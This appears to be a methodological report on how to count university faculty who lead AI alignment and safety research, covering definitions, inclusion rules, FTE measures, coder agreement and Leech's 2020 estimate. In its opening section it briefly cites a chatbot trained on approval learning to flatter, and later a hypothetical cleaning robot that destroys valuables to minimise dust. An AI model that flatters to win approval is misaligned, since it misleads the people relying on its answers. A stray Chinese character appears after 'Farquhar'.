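# Counting university faculty who lead AI alignment and safety research

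## What a count of AI safety faculty measures

AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, attack them to find weaknesses before someone hostile does (red-teaming), study how trained models work internally (interpretability) and develop ways to supervise systems that may one day be more capable than their supervisors. They work in companies, government institutes, charities and universities.

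AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Because developers cannot write an intention into a model directly, they train it on a measurable stand-in, such as people's ratings of its answers. A model can learn to score well on the stand-in without doing what was intended. For example, a chatbot trained on approval may learn to flatter. Safety is broader than alignment because it also covers harm from systems that do exactly what their users want, such as helping someone build a weapon.

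Nobody keeps an official register of the professors who lead AI alignment and safety research, so their number has to be estimated. Anyone estimating it first has to decide who qualifies as a professor, which research qualifies as safety research, and whether to count people, working time or laboratories.

### Who wants the number

Charitable funders have the most obvious use for a faculty count. Other things equal, a grant does more good in a subject that few others fund, so a funder worried about AI has to judge how neglected safety research is. The 2023 forum post *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, by a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, predicted that public interest in AI risk would add more safety researchers in academia than outside it. It advised grantmakers to consider favouring work that universities would not do. The author called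 the evidence weak. It consisted of one Amsterdam academic who wanted to design a course and four others who had begun to read about the subject. One commenter wanted the trend measured and another asked how growth in academia compared with growth in industry, but nobody in the thread offered a figure.

Doctoral applicants need the names of possible advisers as much as a total, and two public registers of computer science professors exist largely for them. The maintainers of CSRankings, a website that ranks departments by their publications at leading conferences, describe prospective graduate students as their primary audience in the site's *FAQ*. Huang, in *Computer Science Open Data*, calls his collection the data he wished he had when applying for doctoral programmes. Both registers decide whom to list by whether a professor can be the sole adviser of a doctoral student in computer science.

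A university deciding whether to open a post in AI safety needs to know how many people could fill it and how many rival departments already employ someone in the field. The forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* described a shortage of experienced researchers able to mentor others as the main bottleneck, which seems to support endowing chairs. A commenter replied that a university would happily take money for a professorship in the safety of artificial general intelligence, spend it on whatever its professors would have done anyway, and add the new phrase to press releases and CVs. This is relabelling, in which a researcher's work starts to carry the name of AI safety although its content has changed little. If the commenter is right, a headcount can rise without any new research.

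### What a principal investigator does

A count of AI safety faculty counts principal investigators (PIs), meaning researchers who lead a group, set its questions, hold funding in their own name and can supervise doctoral students. Funding agencies use the term more narrowly, for a role on one project. For example, *Definitions of Categories of Personnel* (2023), from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), gives the title to whoever takes responsibility for a project's scientific or technical direction. NSF does not distinguish between PIs and co-PIs in scientific stature. At UC Santa Cruz, a PI's duties include designing the study, writing the proposal, reporting to the sponsor and certifying what the project spends.

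The narrow and wide senses usually apply to the same people. Stanford's *Principal Investigator Eligibility and Criteria for Exceptions* reserves the role for the university's professoriate because PIs determine the intellectual direction of research and train graduate students. But the exceptions matter to anyone working from a grant list. Stanford lets postdoctoral researchers hold career development awards in their own names if the grant never supports a graduate student, so a researcher with such an award leads a grant without leading a group. At UC Santa Cruz, graduate students often appear as co-PIs on applications for ethical review of their own studies. Also, not everyone who is eligible to be a PI acts as one. Santa Cruz, for example, extends eligibility to teaching professors, who spend most of their working week teaching.

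It makes sense to count PIs separately because the rest of a university group depends on them. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which surveys North American computing departments every year, expects tenure-track faculty to spend 40–60% of their time on research, win grants, pay everyone who works on their research and advise graduate students (*Taulbee Survey Definition Guide*, CRA, 2025). Research assistants are typically paid from their adviser's grants, and postdoctoral researchers hold temporary posts under a senior colleague. Students and postdocs also move on after a few years, many of them to other subjects, whereas a tenured professor may train new people for three decades.

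Company researchers work under a different arrangement. A team leader at an AI developer may direct more people and far more computing power than any professor. But her employer can change the questions she works on, she holds no grant of her own, and she cannot supervise a doctorate unless a university appoints her.

Existing statistics don't keep these categories separate. The international standard for counting research staff is the *Frascati Manual 2015*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It classes doctoral students engaged in research as "researchers", so most people in a national total of AI researchers counted this way are not PIs. CRA's guide is also inconsistent, listing postdocs under "research faculty" in its comparison of faculty types but stating three pages later that they are not faculty.

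The OECD classifies people by the tasks they perform and warns against relying on job title, degree, seniority or form of employment alone, since a young researcher may run a complex project on which an older colleague gives technical support. A count of PIs needs the same approach because titles don't reliably show who leads research.

### What the titles mean in different countries

In the United States, almost everyone on the tenure track has "professor" in their title from the start. British universities traditionally reserved the word for the most senior rank, and continental European systems have their own ranks. The ranks correspond roughly as follows:

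| Stage | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | France | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First independent post | Assistant professor | Lecturer | Junior professor; leader of an independent junior group | *Maître de conférences* | *Universitair docent* |
| Middle | Associate professor | Senior lecturer, reader | W2 professor | *Maître de conférences* with the habilitation | *Universitair hoofddocent* |
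| Senior | Professor | Professor | W3 professor, often with a chair | *Professeur des universités* | *Hoogleraar* |

A search for "professor" on departmental web pages therefore finds a 32-year-old in Michigan but misses her counterpart in Manchester. Some British universities, including Oxford and Cambridge, have since adopted American-style titles, so the error also varies within Britain. The title "lecturer" can cause the opposite error, because it usually means a full academic post with research and doctoral students in Britain but a teaching post in the United States. CRA classifies American lecturers as instructors, and at Santa Cruz they are not eligible to be PIs.

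In some continental European countries, some researchers who lead groups cannot formally supervise a doctorate alone. French researchers need a qualification called the habilitation before they can direct a thesis on their own. Dutch law reserved the equivalent right for full professors until 2017, when universities became able to extend it to other staff. A German chair can contain several team leaders who raise money and guide students while the chairholder remains the examiner of record. The sole-adviser test that suits CSRankings would exclude many of these people. A fairer test would count anyone who leads a group on their own funding and does the actual supervising, even if a senior colleague has to countersign. This would include some borderline cases from large German chairs, where a compiler should check that the team leader holds the grant.

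### Appointments that need a rule

**Research professors** hold non-tenure-track posts, typically on one-year renewable contracts, and CRA puts their research time at 60–80%. Academic Analytics, a company that keeps a database of faculty research activity, includes them where the university expects scholarly work of them. Arizona State University (ASU) lets them lead sponsored projects on the same terms as tenured faculty. CSRankings leaves them out because they are off the tenure track. The count should include research professors who have their own grant and their own doctoral students, but not research scientists who work in someone else's group, whatever their title. The title also needs checking, since Santa Cruz uses "research professor" for faculty recalled to work after retirement.

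A count should include lecturers and readers in Britain, and in systems that follow British usage, if their contracts cover research as well as teaching. It should leave out American lecturers and British staff on teaching-only contracts unless there is evidence that they have a funded group.

**Group leaders at research institutes.** Max Planck institutes in Germany and national research bodies such as Inria in France employ people who do everything a professor does except confer degrees. Their students register at a partner university. These leaders are PIs in substance, and they belong in a count of university faculty once a university has given them an appointment or the right to supervise. It is best to list them separately, because readers comparing countries will otherwise mistake differences in how France and America organise research for differences in interest in safety. Institute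 scientists who cannot take students do not belong in the count. For example, under Stanford's rules for SLAC, the national laboratory it operates, senior staff scientists may lead certain grants, but a member of the professoriate must mentor any graduate student on the project.

"Adjunct" can be a second title for a professor whose main post is in another department, such as a philosopher whom computer science allows to advise its students. She already counts through her main post. The title can also go to an outsider with a part-time or unpaid connection, often a company researcher who teaches a course. At Santa Cruz, an adjunct needs special permission to lead a grant without a salaried appointment of at least 50%. That is a sensible threshold for the count, with the added condition that the adjunct advises at least one doctoral student. Visitors count at the university that employs them,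 not at the host.

**Emeriti.** Retired professors are a problem in a count that uses web pages, because departments seldom take the pages down. When the US National Research Council compared doctoral programmes in 2006–07, it excluded emeriti unless they had supervised a dissertation or been the main teacher of a doctoral course within the past three years (*A Data Based Assessment of Research Doctorate Programs*). Only the dissertation criterion fits the definition of a PI. The count includes emeriti only if they have supervised a thesis in the past three years and have a live grant.

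Counting faculty who are on leave at AI companies probably changes the total more in AI than it would in most subjects, and existing rules differ on whether to include them. In its *Medical Faculty Definition (Medical Insight)*, Academic Analytics asks universities to list people on unpaid leave if the university expects them back. CSRankings requires an appointment of at least 75% for the whole academic year, and its published criteria do not mention leave. CRA acknowledges in its *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (2025) that some faculty hold joint appointments with industry, but in its survey guide it asks departments to report only people who are full time at the institution.

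One defensible rule is to count a professor on leave only while the university holds her post open and she still supervises at least one doctoral student. If she is away entirely and her students have moved to other advisers, she counts as a company researcher for the time being. Some readers will find this too strict, since most people on leave are supposed to return. Printing the number of professors on leave who were excluded beside the total lets those readers add them back.

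The OECD warns that adding up institutions' reports of their own staff includes a person with several affiliations several times, so the total counts jobs rather than people. Building the list from individual names avoids this. Each person counts once, under the university that pays the larger share of their salary or, if the shares are equal, the one where most of their students are. A list for applicants can still show both universities.

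A count can also go wrong when professors change jobs during the year. The OECD describes three ways to take a headcount: on a given date, as an average over the year, or as everyone present at any time in the year. It prefers a given date and notes that the last option can lead to double counting. Academics tend to change jobs in summer, so a date in the middle of the autumn term works well. Academic Analytics uses 1 November for its medical lists. A professor who has signed a contract with a new university but not started by that date still counts at her old one, even if the new one has announced her appointment.

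### Headcount, full-time equivalent and groups

A clean list can yield at least three numbers, including the headcount and the full-time equivalent (FTE). The headcount is the number of people who meet the rule for inclusion, each counted once. The FTE is working time expressed in full-time posts, so two people at half time make one FTE. No one can exceed one FTE in a year, so the FTE total never exceeds the headcount.

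If one professor gives 20% of her time to safety and a colleague gives all of hers, the headcount is 2 and the full-time equivalent (FTE) is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2. Both are correct, but a funder who saw only the headcount would think the field had two full-time leaders.

The total of 1.2 FTE in this example treats the percentages as shares of all working time. Professors also teach and sit on committees, and the OECD counts only the hours spent on research. CRA describes a traditional split for an assistant professor of 40% research, 40% teaching and 20% service. If both colleagues follow that split, and the percentages describe their research time, the first spends 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of a working year on safety and the second spends 0.4, which reduces the total to 0.48 FTE. The OECD also advises statisticians to exclude anyone below 0.1 FTE, about 20 working days a year, from both the headcount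 and the FTE total. That rule excludes the first professor, leaving a headcount of 1 and a total of 0.4 FTE.

The OECD devised its floor to separate research from other work, not to divide research among subjects, so using it here is optional. But some floor is necessary, because a great many machine learning professors have their names on one paper that touches on safety. For faculty, it is more practical to set the floor as a share of research than as a share of working time, because publications and grants give some idea of how a professor divides her research but not her week. The OECD recommends time-use surveys for universities that lack better records. Without such a survey, every FTE figure for safety faculty depends on guesses about how professors divide their time, and the headcount is more reliable.

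The number of groups is a third quantity. Two professors may direct one laboratory together, and one professor may run a large centre with several teams, so this number can be higher or lower than the headcount, depending on what the compiler counts as a group. This makes it a poor measure for comparing universities. A student choosing where to apply cares about headcount, specifically the number of professors taking students this year. FTE is more useful to a funder asking how neglected the subject is, because ten professors who each spend 10% of their time on it add up to one full-time professor.

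### Why a total for the workforce will not do

Most published figures for the size of the field cover everyone who works in it, so taking a fraction of one is an unreliable way to estimate the number of faculty. Suppose the two professors above run a joint laboratory with four doctoral students and a postdoc, all five working full time on safety. By the simple reckoning, the laboratory has seven people, 6.2 FTE, two PIs and one group. If the same city also has a company with 50 safety researchers, the local workforce is 57, but there are still only two PIs. If the company then hires the second professor away from the university, the workforce stays at 57 but the number of PIs falls to one.

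No stable ratio converts a count of faculty into a count of everyone working on AI safety, because companies, charities and government institutes can add staff in a year when universities add none. Lists of safety organisations often record a professor's group as a single row with a full-time-equivalent estimate, which combines the professor with her students. These lists also tend to miss professors who do safety research but don't label it "safety".

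### Three definitions of the subject

As that last group of professors shows, academics and people outside universities do not always mean the same thing by AI safety. A commenter under *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* pointed to the University of York's safe autonomy laboratory and to the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Both belong to a tradition with a long record of funding, and the commenter thought that people worried about catastrophe from advanced AI had mostly overlooked it. Whether such work counts depends on which of three definitions the compiler adopts.

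The narrow definition of AI safety covers only research whose stated aim is to prevent catastrophe or loss of control from advanced AI. The middle definition adds safety work on frontier models (the most capable current models), whatever its stated aim. This includes interpretability, red-teaming and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to keep working under hostile inputs). The broad definition adds work on general robustness, explainability (the effort to give users reasons for a model's outputs, which is older and wider than interpretability), and bias and fairness in any deployed AI system.

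## Rules for deciding which research is AI safety

The three definitions describe kinds of research, but a compiler has to decide which people to count. A coder therefore judges each piece of a professor's recent work and then checks whether enough of it qualifies. To judge a piece, the coder can consider its subject, the purpose its authors state, whether it would help prevent a catastrophe, and whether the researcher calls it AI safety.

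### Four tests for a piece of work

Topic is the easiest test to apply because a coder needs only titles and abstracts, but it lets in a lot of work that doesn't belong. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two indexes of academic literature for papers combining a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". This search, plus papers they found through citations, produced 2,783 papers. They kept 383, or about 14%, after removing papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use. Part of the problem is that search terms can be ambiguous. For example, "alignment" can mean lining up two images, as Silva points out in *Whose Safety?* (2026).

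A hand-written list of topics avoids that confusion, but some topics belong to more than one field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers from AI safety organisations, individual safety researchers and an earlier review. Interpretability, malicious use and shifts between training data and real-world data came up in both sets. In interpretability, ethics researchers mostly studied explanations for people affected by automated decisions, whereas safety researchers wanted to monitor and control the model, so a coder who looks only at the topic cannot tell the two kinds of research apart.

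Stated aim does separate them. Coders can find it in abstracts, introductions, grant summaries and group web pages, but they need a rule for how prominent it must be. Silva used a language model to score how central safety was to each paper, from 1 (a side note) through 2 (one of two equal goals) to 3 (the main goal), and dropped every paper that scored 1. This removed nearly a third of the conference papers that had passed a first screening as safety research, leaving 2,182 of 3,172.

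This test is unreliable because authors write for reviewers and funders. They can easily add a sentence about catastrophic risk, and a researcher who worries about catastrophe may omit such a sentence for a sceptical audience. The test also misses useful work by people with no interest in safety. The forum post *Unintentional AI safety research* proposes searching technical literature systematically for such work.

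Coders must also decide which aim to look for. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy. They reject the Catastrophic Conception, under which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. Applied to the same faculty, the harm definition would give something close to the broad count, and the catastrophe definition would give something close to the narrow one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also observe that the boundary affects who gets treated as an expert in public debate, so researchers have reasons beyond accuracy to argue over it.

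Funders care most about the third test, likely usefulness, but it is also the hardest to apply. *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, relies on it heavily. It counts technical research that "could, if successful" help reduce existential risk from AI to extremely low levels. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Interpretability research qualifies to the extent that it helps people work out whether a system's future behaviour could cause such a catastrophe. Research on stopping self-driving cars from crashing does not automatically qualify, but it can if it is part of a coherent plan to generalise the methods to existential risk, so two professors could publish nearly identical papers and be classified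 differently.

To apply this test, a coder needs a theory of how a catastrophe would happen and how the research would help avert it. Experts disagree about both, and nobody can check the answer against events. Experts also disagree about the importance of things that are much easier to judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists rating the significance of peer-review comments on a three-way scale agreed about 60% of the time. There is little reason to expect better agreement about a whole research programme.

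Counting researchers who label their own work AI safety requires almost no interpretation, because it only means checking whether their web pages mention the term. But this rule can add people who relabel their research without changing it, and it can miss people who study attacks on language models but call their subject computer security.

Stated aim and topic are the most practical tests for a count that other people can check. The narrow definition depends on stated aim. For the middle and broad definitions, a coder can work mostly from topic, with rules for ambiguous cases. Labels help the coder find candidates, whose work the coder then has to read. Likely usefulness is better left to readers of the list, who may have firm views about which research will matter.

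### Two written definitions

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University publishes statistics on research by subject. It wrote its own definition of AI safety research because it could not find an authoritative one. Under this definition, an article must focus on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. Staff refined the definition over several rounds of using it to label articles, and ETO then trained a classifier on their labels.

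Under ETO's explicit rules, "focused on" means that safety must be the main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated article is not enough. The connection to safety must also be direct. An article on methods for making AI systems follow utilitarian values probably qualifies, while one arguing that utilitarian ethics is the best theory, and that AI developers should therefore favour it, probably does not.

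Developers seldom write down a system's "intended functions", so ETO's coders assume that nobody intends what a reasonable outsider would condemn. For example, they assume that carmakers do not want their cars to kill people and that lenders do not want their credit-scoring systems to discriminate illegally. Discrimination therefore counts as a malfunction, so the definition covers bias. "Side effects" must follow directly from what a deployed system does, so ETO would exclude an article about how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government.

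ETO's list of included topics is long:

- robustness, including hostile inputs and unfamiliar data
- explainability
- undesired bias in AI systems or their data
- alignment with human values and intentions, and the specification of goals
- monitoring, control and testing of deployed systems
- cooperation between AI systems and humans or other agents
- governance, training and design measures that affect how a system performs

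The rules ordinarily exclude most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, theoretical arguments about what fairness means, research agendas, studies of AI research, and the use of AI to solve other safety problems, such as crime. Public policy research is "less likely" to qualify, as are articles whose main contribution is to reframe a problem. Coders should leave out any article whose relevance is unclear.

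McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, defined AI safety much more briefly, as work done to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. He excluded bias and self-driving car safety, which he considered short-term problems. He also used "AI alignment" as another name for the whole field, whereas this report uses it for one part of the field. He divided the work into technical and non-technical research. The non-technical part covers governance, policy and studies of the field, such as his own post.

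Put side by side, the definitions differ in both directions:

| Research | ETO | McAleese |
|---|---|---|
| Making image classifiers resist noisy data | Yes | Only if the aim is to reduce existential risk |
| Reducing bias in hiring software | Yes | No |
| Aligning models with human intentions | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to reduce existential risk |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Mostly no | Only if the aim is to reduce existential risk |
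| Public policy on existential risk from AI | Less likely | Yes, as non-technical research |
| A research agenda for preventing loss of control | No | Probably yes |
| Counting AI safety researchers | No | Yes |

ETO describes its definition as "broad by design", but it leaves out some researchers whom McAleese's definition includes. For example, a law professor who writes only about international agreements to prevent an AI catastrophe clearly fits McAleese's definition but would probably not fit ETO's. The broad definition in the previous section would include her, because it contains everything in the narrow one. Anyone who uses ETO's wording for a broad count has to add such people separately.

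McAleese's definition has a different problem because it depends on researchers' aims, which he could not observe directly. He used staff pages, enquiries, publications and LinkedIn to estimate how many researchers at each organisation met it. His estimates were in full-time equivalents and covered all research staff, not just faculty. For the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a university centre with a wide range of interests, his first central estimate was 10 non-technical researchers. A commenter objected that few of the centre's people focused on safety. McAleese counted 21 research fellows there, many of whom also worked elsewhere, and within two days of publishing he had cut the estimate to 4 without changing the definition.

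Rules for recurring borderline cases would have reduced disagreement, and Silva's are a good model. In Silva's rules, adversarial robustness counts as safety for language models and AI agents but as general reliability for narrow image models. Attacks that extract training data from language models count as safety, while privacy-preserving learning counts as ethics. Interpretability counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even when the models studied are tiny. Silva calls this definition narrow, but it is close to the middle definition used here.

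Silva also measured how much such rules matter by reclassifying 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had earlier labelled as safety under a broader definition. Only 27.3% remained safety research under Silva's rules, while 31.0% became reliability or explainability research, 32.1% became general machine learning and 9.6% became ethics. These figures count papers rather than people, and part of the change came from papers that used safety vocabulary in another sense. But if a professor's safety papers were all about general robustness, none of them would still count as safety research.

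### How much of a person's work must qualify

Once a coder has judged the papers, the compiler needs a second threshold. McAleese set out to count only full-time researchers, or their equivalent in part-timers. Hardly any professor would pass as full time, so a count of faculty needs a lower bar, based on the share of a person's recent research that qualifies:

*Count person i if PIᵢ = 1 and sᵢ ≥ c, where sᵢ = qᵢ / nᵢ.*

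Here PIᵢ is 1 if person i is a PI and 0 otherwise, nᵢ is the number of research papers she led over a fixed period, qᵢ is the number of those that qualify as safety research, and c is the chosen cut-off.

A three-year period is reasonable. A single year often contains too few papers, and ten years would count people for work they have abandoned. In machine learning, the head of the group is usually the last author, so counting only a professor's last-author papers avoids crediting her with every project she advised on. In law or philosophy, where people publish less and usually alone, the coder may need a longer period and should include books.

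The threshold for people depends on the threshold for papers. Under ETO's main-subject rule or Silva's scoring, a professor who adds a paragraph about safety to every paper has a safety share of 0%. Without a rule of that kind, the same professor would have a share of 100% and pass the cut-off on people.

The share of a professor's papers that are on safety doesn't reflect how much safety research they produce. A professor who leads 40 papers, 8 of them on safety, has a share of 20%. A colleague with 3 safety papers out of 6 has a share of 50%, so a 50% cut-off includes the colleague and excludes the professor, who wrote more than twice as many safety papers. The share is also unstable for people with few papers. For someone with five, reclassifying one changes the share by 20 percentage points.

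The right cut-off depends on the list's purpose. A 20% cut-off includes everyone with a regular line of safety research, which suits a doctoral applicant, because a professor with one active safety project can supervise a thesis on it. A funder or a university looking for a specialist is better served by a 50% cut-off, which includes only people whose main subject is safety. Publishing both lists takes almost no extra work once the coder has recorded the shares.

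### Six invented professors

The table below lists six fictional professors, all of them PIs. It gives the number of papers each has led in three years and how many of those qualify under each definition.

| Professor and main subject | Papers | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: supervising models more capable than their supervisors | 10 | 8 (80%) | 9 (90%) | 9 (90%) |
| B: interpretability of language models | 20 | 5 (25%) | 16 (80%) | 17 (85%) |
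| C: adversarial attacks, mostly on image classifiers | 20 | 0 (0%) | 6 (30%) | 18 (90%) |
| D: fairness in hiring and lending | 15 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 12 (80%) |
| E: reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 25 | 2 (8%) | 6 (24%) | 9 (36%) |
| F: law and policy for advanced AI | 10 | 4 (40%) | 4 (40%) | 5 (50%) |

B's narrow papers are the five that name loss of control as their motivation. C's middle papers are the six about attacks on current frontier models. F's fifth paper concerns bias in a deployed welfare system. Applying the formula gives these headcounts:

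| Cut-off | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 (A, B, F) | 5 (A, B, C, E, F) | 6 (all) |
| 50% | 1 (A) | 2 (A, B) | 5 (A, B, C, D, F) |

The same six people include anywhere from one to six safety faculty, depending on the definition and the cut-off. Moving from the narrow to the broad definition doubles the count at a 20% cut-off and multiplies it by five at 50%. The proportions are invented, so these ratios don't describe real universities, but they show that the effect of the definition depends on the cut-off. Comparing two published counts therefore requires knowing which definition and cut-off each one used.

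Adding up the shares avoids the need for a cut-off and gives totals of 1.53 under the narrow definition, 2.64 under the middle one and 4.31 under the broad one. If papers are a fair guide to how professors divide their research, each total is the equivalent number of professors working only on safety. E then adds a little to every total, rather than being counted under some definitions and not others.

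Two rules can also give the same total but count different people. Suppose that A, E and F mention AI safety on their web pages and the others do not. The label test then gives a count of three, the same as the narrow definition at 20%, but includes E instead of B. ETO's wording could also exclude F. If her four papers on catastrophic risk are all public policy research, a coder following ETO would probably reject them. That would leave her with one qualifying paper in ten, too few to be included at either cut-off, even though the count is supposed to be broad.

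Some of these results depend much more on individual coding decisions than others. F stays in the broad count at 50% only if the coder accepts all five of her papers. A coder would have to reject nine of C's papers to remove her from the same count. A compiler with limited time should therefore double-check the professors closest to the cut-off.

### Testing whether two coders agree

If two people applying the rules to the same professors don't get similar answers, the count depends on who did the coding. Having both code the same sample independently tests this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives criteria for scoring safety papers and a procedure for coders. They first practise on a paper outside the sample, then settle disagreements by written rules, giving the lower score unless the evidence for a higher one is explicit.

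Suppose two coders each classify 100 faculty as safety researchers or not:

| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder 1: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 people, or 80%. But two coders who each said yes to 30% of people at random would also agree quite often. Both would say yes 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and no 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, for a chance agreement of 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved:

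*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the scale that Silva and many others use, 0.41–0.60 is moderate, 0.61–0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. Here, 80% agreement corresponds to only a moderate kappa.

Kappa does not measure whether the coders reach the same total. In this example both report 30 safety faculty, yet they agree on only 20 of the 40 people that at least one of them picked. If Coder 1 had said yes and Coder 2 no to all 20 disputed people, the totals would be 40 and 20, but agreement would still be 80% and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.55.

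Kappa also falls sharply when nearly every case gets the same answer, because chance agreement is then high. Silva had a second language model rescore how central safety or ethics was to each paper. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46, because most papers passed. The gap between percent agreement and kappa was wider in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, where scientists judging whether human reviewers' comments were correct agreed 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12.

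An alternative, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable in such cases. It was 0.79 for Silva's models and 0.81 for the scientists, and would be about 0.66 for the 100 faculty above. But AC1 can overstate agreement when safety researchers are rare, as they are in a list of all computer science faculty. Suppose two coders agree on 2 yeses and 88 noes and disagree on the other 10 people, with each coder saying yes to 5 of them. Agreement is 90%, kappa is 0.23 and AC1 is 0.89, but the coders agree on only 2 of the 12 people whom at least one of them counted. Compilers should publish all four cells of the table so that readers can check for this.

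Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure of agreement that works with more than two coders and allows different pairs to code different items. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used it for 16 volunteer coders and reported values of 0.75 and 0.83 for two sets of reports. Many projects have no such figure. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison of ethics and safety, for instance, one author coded all 3,550 papers.

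High agreement does not prove that the coders are right, since both can make the same mistake. In Silva's check on the models, one author reviewed the papers on which the models disagreed. The author sided with the main model in 29 of 34 disputes about how central the concern was, but in only 12 of 30 about whether a paper belonged in the study. In the other 18, the main model had kept a paper that the author would have dropped. Silva had told it to keep doubtful papers at that stage and remove them later.

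ETO's coders, by contrast, leave doubtful articles out. In the example of 100 faculty, excluding every disputed person gives 20 and including them all gives 40. The default for doubtful cases can therefore double the total, so a compiler should choose it before seeing the results and report it beside the count.

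## Whether robustness, interpretability and fairness faculty should count

Many of the doubtful cases in a count of safety faculty are professors of robustness, interpretability or fairness. Coders who judge them one at a time repeatedly have to decide how much research on the faults of today's systems helps with the dangers that AI safety is supposed to address. A 2020 forum post attempted a numerical answer, and the underlying argument has changed little since.

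### Leech's argument for counting adjacent academics

Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) argues that academics in neighbouring subjects contribute about as much to AI safety as people who explicitly work on it, or more. Leech, then a doctoral student, declared this as a conflict of interest. He was responding to estimates that made the field look tiny. In 2017, for example, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours put the number of people working on making AI safe at fewer than 100. In 2018, Seb Farquhar计 estimated total funding at $9.09 million, but he noted that this excluded anyone working on verification, auditing or transparency for reasons other than AI safety. Leech wanted to know how much those people contribute.

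He used "EA safety", after the effective altruism movement, as a label for research at specialist institutes, in the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI, and by independent researchers. His argument has five steps:

1. EA safety is small even beside a single academic subfield.
2. Research on capabilities (what AI systems can do) overlaps with research on short-term safety.
3. Research on short-term safety overlaps with research on long-term safety.
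4. AI safety is therefore less neglected than the usual figures imply.
5. Academia will probably do more safety research over time and may eventually dwarf EA safety.

Leech supported the claim about size with a review of research from 2019 that covered about 110 AI researchers, most of them in or near EA safety. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and he knew of 37 who worked on the subject full time.

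Capabilities and short-term safety overlap most visibly in robustness. If noise reliably breaks a system, the system is both unsafe and not very good. Ben Garfinkel, whom Leech cites in the comments, gives the example of a cleaning robot whose only goal is to minimise dust. It might throw away dusty valuables or tear open cushions, so nobody could sell it until its developers had solved this alignment problem.

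The overlap between short-term and long-term safety is more controversial. Leech needs only the weak hypothesis that at least some work on current systems will transfer to aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. He also offers a very weak version, in which the work helps indirectly, for instance by persuading sceptical specialists that there is a problem. He draws support from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which calls an AI system "prepotent" if people could not stop it, whether or not it matches human abilities in general. If a prepotent system could cause a catastrophe without being AGI, it might resemble today's systems more closely than AGI would, and research on today's systems would be more relevant.

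Leech listed mainstream academic work that has turned out to matter for alignment, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from how they behave, and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it. He also cited Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which worked on many of the relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment. Its faculty would probably belong in a broad count, but a narrow one could easily miss them.

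### The formula

Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He multiplied this by the share of their work that is relevant to long-term safety:

*SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)*

- SR is the safety-relevant share of academic AI research.
- C is the share of AI research that is about capabilities.
- CS is the share of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety.
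- S is the share of AI research that is about short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety research that overlaps with long-term safety.

Leech said that none of these parameters is obvious and invited readers to substitute their own. To illustrate with values that are not his, a field of 90,000 people might have C at 90%, CS at 5%, S at 5% and SL at 20%. Capabilities research would then contribute 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.9% and short-term safety research 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%, for a relevant share of 1.9%, equivalent to 1,710 people.

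Leech then assumed that adjacent academic work is 80% less effective than the same amount of work aimed explicitly at AGI. This reduces 1,710 people to the equivalent of 342. He set the discount high because he wanted a lower bound. For the same reason, he ignored some of academia's advantages, such as senior researchers who can train junior ones, influence over policy and access to government money.

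Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption changed | Before the discount | After the discount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,710 | 342 |
| Field of 84,000 | 1,596 | 319 |
| Field of 103,000 | 1,957 | 391 |
| CS of 20% | 4,140 | 828 |
| SL of 2% | 171 | 34 |
| SL of 50% | 4,275 | 855 |
| Discount of 98% | 1,710 | 34 |

SL matters a great deal because it multiplies both terms, so the formula can be rewritten as SL × (C × CS + S). The size of the field hardly matters. Someone who thinks research on current systems has almost nothing to do with long-term safety will get a result near zero however many academics there are, which Leech accepted. The formula also applies the same SL to capabilities research that happens to overlap with safety as to research that was about safety from the start, which seems generous to the capabilities research.

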